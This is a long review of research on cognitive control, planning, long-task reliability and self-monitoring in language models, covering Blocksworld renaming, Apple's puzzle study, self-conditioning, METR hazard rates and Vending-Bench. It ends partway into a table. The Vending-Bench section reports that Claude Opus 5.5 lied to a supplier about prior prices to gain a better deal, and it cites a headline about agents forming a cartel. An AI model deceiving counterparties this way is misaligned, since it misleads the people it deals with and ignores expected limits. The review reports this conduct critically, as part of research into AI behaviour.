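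In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) separated the effects of format and ability more carefully by giving ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three clinical tests in both text and images. The best models matched or exceeded people on all three text versions. These models did worse on the image versions, whereas format made no significant difference to people in one of the tests, a search for hidden tokens.

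In that search, tokens appear in a set of boxes one after another, and a player should not reopen a box that cannot hold one. People find it hard to remember where they have looked. The models were given the full history and still made avoidable moves. When the researchers added text that contained no new information to the images, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the search once it could read the boxes easily.

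The models did best on card sorting, the test of flexible switching, where more of them reached the human range than on the other two tests. The weaker models usually found the correct rule from the images but then stopped following it or returned to one that feedback had already shown to be wrong. These are failures of goal maintenance and switching, so better image perception alone would probably not fix them.

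Reasoning could also lower scores. On a text version of a pattern-completion test with eight options, the models whose reasoning could be switched off scored higher without it. Haznitrama and colleagues think long chains of thought let the wrong options confuse the model. If so, written reasoning can add interference as well as overcome it. The comparison with humans is less certain, because only 11 people took the search and card-sorting tests.

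### Is control one ability in models?

If the parts of control were related in models as they are in people, a model that did well on the flanker and go/no-go tasks should do better on the Stroop task than its general ability would predict.

Hou and colleagues tested this by sorting their 13 tests into five groups, with Stroop, flanker and go/no-go together as cognitive control. They left out one family of models at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining families, first using general ability alone and then adding each model's scores on other tests in the same group. The extra scores reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. They then tried every way of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, 600,600 in all. About one in seven of these groupings did at least as well as the psychologists' categories.

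To check whether the prediction failed only because the method couldn't detect grouping, the researchers simulated scores with grouping about as strong as in one large human sample. The psychologists' categories beat at least 95% of the random groupings in 97 simulations out of 100, so the real models probably don't have grouping that strong. However, a direct comparison between models and people was inconclusive because the interval for the difference included zero.

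The models do share a general dimension, which accounts for 39% of the variation in their scores and is closely related to size. Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Their clinical tests correlated with that factor but also measured something beyond it, so control is not just general ability. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten models that found strong working memory alongside weak control.

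Human scores on different tests of control are also only weakly correlated, so the lack of clear grouping isn't by itself evidence of a gap. The correlations in people are weak partly because each score is noisy. Noise is a poor explanation for the models, whose scores on most of the tests in CogBattery were highly consistent. The largest models showed about as much Stroop interference as people but made false matches on 2-back about six times as often. Progress on one test of control is therefore a poor guide to progress on another.

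## Can models plan in unfamiliar problems?

In a planning problem, a model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal under stated rules. Such problems are a good test of whether models can plan in unfamiliar cases, because researchers can disguise a problem so that a remembered solution no longer helps.

The usual test is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems for language models, gives the rules in plain English. As *ARBOR* (2026) reprints them, the hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

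Suppose that C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, putting A on B and putting B on C, and a good planner doesn't go straight for either one. Stacking B on C first leaves A at the bottom of the pile. Clearing A and stacking it on B first covers B, which still has to go onto C.

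### Why rename the blocks?

Blocksworld is an old puzzle, so a model may have seen many solutions in training. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which developed PlanBench in 2022, therefore made a second version called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated English words, so that one object can "feast" another. A later version uses random strings. All three versions have the same logic, so the renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, but it prevents a model from relying on remembered text about blocks.

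Renaming also makes a problem harder to read. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, objects that the Mystery version conflicts with ordinary English usage and that the random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to a person. A lower score could therefore reflect reading difficulty as well as the loss of remembered solutions. But the strange words don't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems and only 10% of the renamed ones even when the prompt explained how to translate them back.

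### The arrival of o1-preview

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reviews two years of results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the older models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. Most of the others solved no renamed problems unless the prompt included a worked example, and even then none reached 5%.

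OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When the new names were random strings, it still solved 37.3%. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a delivery puzzle, where the model's score fell from 94% to 52% after renaming.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this jump. Under the p^L formula, scores of 0.8% and 52.8% on the renamed problems correspond to per-step accuracies of about 62% and 94% for a ten-step plan. The per-step error rate still fell sixfold between two models released less than two months apart.

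Kambhampati's group had long argued that language models retrieve approximate answers and cannot really plan, but it concluded that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature" from its predecessors. The scores support this claim of a break between generations in that o1 scored much higher than earlier models and solved problems they could not. The group could only guess at how o1 did this, because OpenAI kept the model's reasoning hidden.

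The new ability was still unreliable. On 110 larger problems, with six to twenty blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, even with the ordinary names. The researchers also altered 100 small problems to make their goals impossible. The model recognised 27 of them as unsolvable and gave a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54. Running o1-preview cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a planning program, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

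*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argued that if language models cannot reason carefully in novel situations, and scaling does not fix this, AGI within a few years is less plausible. It treated the failures on renamed Blocksworld as the strongest evidence that scaling would not help. Its author later added a note at the top saying that o1-preview's results should "update us significantly toward LLMs being capable of general reasoning".

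That was a reasonable revision, because a large gain on renamed problems was evidence about whether models can plan in unfamiliar problems. Unreliability alone, a simpler explanation also discussed in the post, could not explain why renaming had hurt performance so much. An unreliable model's small errors add up over many steps, but renaming doesn't add any steps.

### Frontier models against planning programs

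PlanBench's small problems soon became too easy to show differences between the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight puzzles from a 2023 planning competition. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than a thousand steps. The models had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The renamed version replaced every name with a random string. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026.

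| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved after renaming | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks in either version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow win on the ordinary tasks depends on two puzzles, one about serving sandwiches and one about collecting spanners. On the other six, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Using the best of the three tested programs for each puzzle would have solved 253. The programs also ran on one processor core with a 30-minute limit, a tiny fraction of the computing power the models used. Still, a general-purpose model that performs about as well as competition winners plans far better than one that can't stack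 three blocks.

Renaming lowers recent models' scores much less than it lowered those of the first models, though the drop has not shrunk with every release. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of ordinary tasks, but after renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 19 fewer. This difference is evidence against a dependence on familiar names built into all language models, which should affect models of similar skill about equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop small enough that chance may account for some of it, since the model solved four more tasks in one puzzle after renaming.

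Renaming still makes tasks harder for models than accuracy alone shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one. People would presumably also slow down. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with programs, not with people, so a small remaining disadvantage on renamed tasks is poor evidence of a gap between models and humans.

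Renaming doesn't always hide the puzzle. In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure alone, but it never identified the remaining four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by 5% on those four and by about 7% on the puzzles it recognised. If recognition kept its scores up, the drop should have been larger on the puzzles it never identified.

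The results for Blocksworld alone give some idea of how performance has changed with problem size.

| Blocks | Model | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 1% |
| 3–5 | o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| 6–20 | o1-preview | 24% | – |
| 5–477 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 7% |
| 5–477 | GPT-5 | 47% | 27% |
| 5–477 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 69% |

The first two rows use the English-word renaming, and the last three use random strings. Large Blocksworld problems also need less foresight than they seem to, because any valid plan counts. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This always works, and it avoids both traps in the three-block example. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and the planning programs still have a decisive advantage at it.

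Most of the improvement seems to come from writing out the reasoning. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved no renamed tasks, while GPT-5 solved 152. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured latent planning, in which the model does not write out the steps. Without examples to imitate, GPT-5.4 reached a depth of five steps, only one more than GPT-4o.

### Apple's collapsing puzzles

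The best-known case for a limit predates most of these results. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models progressively larger versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 31 with five disks and 255 with eight. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be left with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The fourth was a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks.

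On the easiest problems, models without a long chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium problems, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost always failed with eight. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As problems neared the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their length limits.

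The collapse is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so under the p^L formula it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 70% of seven-disk puzzles would solve about 49% with eight disks and 24% with nine. o1-preview's success rate in Blocksworld also fell faster than the formula predicts. Even if all its small problems had needed only two steps, its 97.8% score on them would imply 64% on 40-step problems, far above the 23.6% it achieved. Larger problems evidently made each step less reliable, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

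Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. They argue that carrying out an algorithm should be much easier than inventing one. But the models had probably already learned the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi, in which case the prompt gave them no new information. The researchers answer this objection by pointing to the same result in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Yet the algorithm they gave for that puzzle was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, which leaves the model nearly all the work of finding the solution. The experiment is better evidence of trouble carrying out long procedures than of an inability to plan.

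### Were the puzzles fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, made three objections. The first was that long solutions run into output limits. Some models stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long. But at Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a model with 64,000 tokens has room for a twelve-disk solution, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around the fortieth of 255, so the models were making mistakes and not just stopping early.

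The second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find one. They later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. This correction does not affect the models' failures at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate. This shows that the models can state the method, but it is weak evidence of planning because programs for this puzzle are common online. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar argument for excluding tools, comparing it to a teacher who has students solve integrals by hand to see whether they understand integration. As with the Stroop test, using code removes the difficulty that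 the test was meant to measure.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output limits as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together struggled from four disks onwards, usually because they repeated legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

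In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but requires very little thought. With room for three, there are few safe routes, and the solver has to look ahead. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a problem requires.

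The three-stack version of Blocksworld supports this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of Apple's four-block problems, about the same as its score on Corrêa's tasks, which have between five and 477 blocks. In Apple's version, the three-stack limit kept the model from spreading the blocks out on the table, and the prompt called for the fewest moves.

### Marcus, Kambhampati and their critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the Apple results confirm an argument he has made since 1998. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he writes that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He thinks language models that can't reliably solve a puzzle from introductory programming courses are very unlikely to lead to AGI. Shojaee and colleagues similarly suggest that models fail at River Crossing because few examples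 of it exist online.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the later results well. Crossings with 100 pairs must be rarer online than crossings with five, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on them. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a forum post, argues that the Apple researchers overlooked mundane explanations in favour of a grand one. The need to look ahead is a less dramatic explanation that also fits Corrêa's results. Models did best on puzzles with repetitive solutions and trailed the planning programs in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a grid and can't pull them back.

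Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that people fail for lack of memory, which is no excuse for a machine. That is a fair standard for a product, but it doesn't settle whether models and people plan differently. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that the argument rested on the models' failure to follow a given algorithm and on their reasoning, which he did not consider logical. It did not depend on people having no limits.

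Kambhampati takes a more moderate position. He told Marcus that models don't reliably learn any single algorithm, but learn to approximate an algorithm's steps over longer and longer stretches of reasoning. If so, better models should solve longer problems before they fail, but there should always be a length at which they fail. Blocksworld results fit this so far, since o1-preview struggled beyond about 28 steps and the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested produced several valid plans of more than 200. But the same pattern would appear if models were learning general methods and carrying them out more and more reliably. Kambhampati's practical advice, to have a separate program check each plan, makes sense in both cases, because a model that usually plans well can still produce an invalid plan.

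It is less clear whether models can plan in problems where more than the names are unfamiliar, because all these puzzles have published rules that may have been in the training data. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses several varieties of logic puzzle, which require long chains of deduction but no plan of action. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6% of them with extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 solved 27%, a large gain in one generation.

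## Do models stay on course over long tasks?

A model can have the right plan and still make mistakes carrying it out. Results on the Apple puzzles suggested this, but a model that fails at River Crossing may never have had a workable plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, therefore designed a task in which the model gets the plan and the knowledge it needs in advance, and only has to follow instructions.

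The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If CHAIR is 12, RIVER is −40 and APPLE is 7, the correct answers are 12, −28 and −21. The task gives the model both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary).

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. *Turn accuracy* counts every correct addition, even if the previous total was wrong. *Task accuracy* counts only runs with no mistakes so far.

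They first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had 4 to 32 billion weights and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Under the p^L formula, a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have kept it above 50% for about 69 turns, so its per-turn accuracy over those 15 turns can't have averaged much more than 95%.

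Larger models lasted for more turns, even though extra knowledge could not help with the task and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger network may have several internal routes to the same answer, which would cancel out some errors. They tried to imitate this by combining several answers from one model, but did not get a similar gain.

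### How earlier errors cause new ones

Turn accuracy also fell as a run went on. A longer context might be harder to use, or the model's earlier mistakes might lead to more mistakes. The same question came up with the long Stroop lists, where a few wrong answers could have set the pattern for the rest. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

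Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record had no errors, which means scale had largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy still dropped as the researchers added errors.

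This is probably because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more. The same tendency helps a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but in a run that has gone wrong, the examples are the model's own wrong answers. The instructions and the dictionary are still in the context window, so the model has everything it needs to get the next sum right. Self-conditioning is therefore a clear failure of cognitive control, in which earlier errors pull the model away from a goal it could still follow.

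The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models running in thinking mode. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason before each answer, and their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not remove it completely.

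### Is this the break between generations?

This result is a better candidate for a qualitative gap than o1-preview's scores on renamed Blocksworld. Those scores came from models built by different companies with different training, while these models come from one family and the task requires almost no knowledge. The pattern of mistakes is also harder to explain as a steady gain in accuracy, because reasoning models that were merely more accurate should still get worse as the record fills with errors, only from a higher starting point. Making models larger didn't remove this decline but changing the training method did, as one would expect if the older method had a limit.

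The thinking models may have stayed on course by avoiding the bad examples in their earlier answers rather than resisting them, much as a person could avoid the Stroop effect by blurring their vision. When Sinha and colleagues read the models' chains of thought, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The software also removed the chains of thought from previous turns, so each turn started fairly fresh. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which a few lines of code can do.

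Ignoring bad material is still a form of control if the model does it without help. To test whether reasoning models can resist their earlier errors, researchers could use a task in which some earlier answers are essential and others are wrong. A model that ignores all its earlier answers would fail that task.

Reasoning also lets models do much more in a single turn. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate per step that the p^L formula implies for each result.

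| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Best models without a chain of thought | no more than 6 | at least 1 in 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. This looks like a jump in ability, but reasoning models also differ widely in degree. GPT-5 completed about 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap almost as large as the one between Gemini and the models without written reasoning.

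It is unclear how far the finding extends. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including online shopping and household tasks described in text, but their evidence that thinking removes it comes from the running-total task. They also say their results describe current models and might change with further training. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), offers some support from real agent runs. Its researchers read transcripts of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas older ones repeated failed actions.

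### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In the running-total task, every step is alike and researchers can measure how accuracy changes from turn to turn. With most long tasks, they know only whether the agent succeeded in the end. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, can help estimate what happened in between. Its central quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that the agent fails fatally at the next step, given that it hasn't already.

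Self-conditioning can raise the hazard rate only if the run continues after the agent's first mistake. If one wrong total ends the run, the agent has no earlier errors to copy. Most mistakes in ordinary work don't end the task, so small errors can accumulate and make one that does more likely later.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a person. This is the p^L formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

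If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were 0.17 to 0.25 times as long as the 50% horizons. Ord thought the 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

Ord also noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer than it would with a constant failure rate. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on over 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, which would be a real gap between people and models.

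Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard rate changes by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and s sets the overall scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises through the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a k of about 0.37. In response, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis.

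To see how much difference this makes, compare two imaginary systems that each complete 100 steps half the time. One has a constant hazard rate, so its success on L steps is 0.5^(L/100). The other has a falling rate, with

S(L) = 0.5^((L/100)^0.5).

| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success with falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99% | 93% |
| 10 steps | 93% | 80% |
| 32 steps | 80% | 68% |
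| 100 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 400 steps | 6% | 25% |
| 900 steps | 0.2% | 12.5% |

The two systems have the same 50% horizon, so a chart of 50% horizons would show no difference between them. But the first system's 80% horizon is about 32 steps, and the second's is about 10. The second system has a 7% chance of failing at the first step, but by step 100 its risk per step has fallen to about 0.35%, half that of the first system. The first is therefore the better choice for short jobs that must be done reliably, even though the second is four times as likely to finish a 400-step job.

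Hamilton found that better models had lower failure rates overall but no consistent change in k. If k measured the ability to recover from errors, this would suggest a quantitative trend between generations and a lasting gap between models and humans. But the evidence for that reading is weak. Hamilton warns that there is too little data to separate k and s confidently, and the Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's. The two curves also differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's.

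### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate across many tasks can come from mixing easy and hard ones, even if no agent ever recovers from an error. Ord raised this more basic problem in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a 5% risk of failure at each step, and half are easy, with a 0.1% risk. The risk is constant within every task. On 50-step tasks, the agent succeeds at 8% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, an average of 51%. On 100-step tasks, the average is 46%. If all tasks had the same risk, doubling the length would have cut the average from 51% to about 26%. The actual drop is smaller because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at 50 steps and still does well on the easy ones at 100. Someone who saw only the averages might think that the agent had learned to correct itself during a task.

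The human results have the same weakness, since METR's testers also differed in skill. Averaging over strong and weak testers flattens the curve, so people's lower k doesn't show that they recover better.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if β, the steepness of METR's curve, is below 1, a suitable mixture of tasks can produce the curve whether the hazard rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. This applies to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a β of about 0.6. Measuring the same curve more accurately would not show which of the three is happening.

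Running each task more than once shows how much an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, it will succeed twice in a row on about a quarter of them. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, it will succeed twice in a row on half of them.

Zhao uses this to work out whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. An agent that does a one-hour task twice faces the first hour's risk twice. If the hazard rate is constant, its chance of succeeding both times is the same as its chance of completing one two-hour task. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the second hour of the two-hour task is safer than the first, so the agent should complete the long task more often than it completes the short one twice. If the risk rises, it should complete the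 short task twice more often than it completes the long one.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in METR's published runs. In the older set of results, the comparison pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. The newer set is less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

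These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The most important is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture, the same pattern would appear without any change in risk during the task. Zhao's preprint has a single author and relied heavily on AI assistants for its derivations and code, so it would benefit from an independent check. Whether or not the reanalysis holds up, horizon curves cannot show that agents become safer as they go along, or that people recover from errors in a way that models do not.

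### A year with a vending machine

Long runs show more directly how agents go off course. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business in which an agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. None of these tasks is hard on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

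These failures had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so running out of room was probably not the main cause. Self-conditioning, in which each strange message makes another more likely, would explain the loops, but the experiment did not test for it.

The second version is harder. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 and a simulated year, in which it exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers demand refunds. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported an average final balance of just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

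A straight line fitted to the record-setting models' scores rises by $822 a month and fits well, with no visible break. This is weaker evidence of steady progress than it seems, because records can only go up. Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5. The difference could be due to chance, since each model had only five or six runs and the uncertainty on Opus 5's score is about $2,100.

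Money is also an imperfect measure of staying on course. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration, and are good at finding low prices. Steady tool use is evidence of control, but finding low prices is mostly commercial skill. Some of the profit also comes from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about what its previous distributor had charged, quoting prices about a fifth below the real ones. An agent that does this is still pursuing its goal, but it is ignoring limits that most people would expect it to observe.

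Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. Nobody seems to have tested this with human players. Even if the estimate is right, the shortfall could come from poor bargaining or too much trust. In one run, GPT-5.1 remembered its goal but misjudged a supplier, paying before it received the order details and then finding that the company had closed.

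Agents get less help when running a real business than they do in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents invent and run their own companies. One early company, a funeral-programme service, made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so the results so far are weak evidence about whether the agents can stay on course.

### How much of the control comes from outside?

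In Vending-Bench 2, the agent makes every business decision without human intervention. The software supplies some control through tools for taking notes and setting reminders, so the agent doesn't have to search thousands of messages for an old order. But the agent still has to decide what to write down and when to look at it, so most of the control in these runs comes from the model.

In July 2026, one engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The project used about 50 workflows, in which software controls what agents do and in what order. One person can't check every step of so much work, so the agents must have made most of the detailed decisions. But the workflows supplied much of the overall plan, and the original program already defined what the new one had to do.

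Dividing up a project like this can compensate for an unreliable agent. Suppose a job has 50 independent parts and an agent gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all 50 right at the first attempt is less than one in a quadrillion. But if a reliable test catches each failure and the software restarts only that part, the whole job takes about 100 attempts on average. The agent's hazard rate is the same in both cases, because the test does the monitoring and the software acts on the results. A large finished project is therefore poor evidence that a model can stay on course for as long on its own.

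Fewer such tests exist for research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The agents could evidently keep a long technical project going. They may have lacked judgement about which results were worth having, but two cases, assessed by people who already had their own answers, aren't enough to distinguish that from a loss of direction.

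OpenAI's figures give the best idea of how often people step in. More than half of its agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI reports a 35% success rate for tasks of this length, so if the same share applies, its agents completed fewer than 18% of them alone. Some of the interventions may have been trivial, such as supplying a missing password. In others, a person probably noticed that the agent was going wrong and told it to try something else, which the agent would have to do through self-monitoring if it worked alone.

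## Do models notice and correct their own errors?

An agent that works alone has to notice when it is going wrong and adjust, which takes three abilities. A model has a *signal* of error if something in its internal state differs between its right and wrong answers. It *reports* the signal if it says it is unsure, and it *acts* on the signal if it checks or changes the answer, asks for help or declines to answer.

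People can have any of these abilities without the others. Someone on her way to the station may feel uneasy without knowing why, or tell a friend that she probably left the front door unlocked and then catch the train anyway. The LessWrong commenter's model also reports a problem without acting on it when it correctly explains why its approach is failing and then tries it again. A test that records only whether the model fixed its mistake can't show which ability was missing.

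### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It *discriminates* if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose two models answer ten questions and each gets six right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Model B assigns 98% to its six right answers and 90% to its four wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, averaging about 95%, but discarding every answer below 95% would remove all the errors and keep all the right answers. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1 on the measure Hou and colleagues used, which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

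Researchers can fix B's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence, which doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence, but rescaling won't help A. Discrimination therefore matters more for finding errors, while calibration matters when a model has to follow a rule. For example, if a user tells B to answer only when it is at least 80% sure, it will answer every question.

### Reviewing an answer without feedback

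Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. The models received no feedback on whether they had been right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and common-sense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
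|---|---|---|---|
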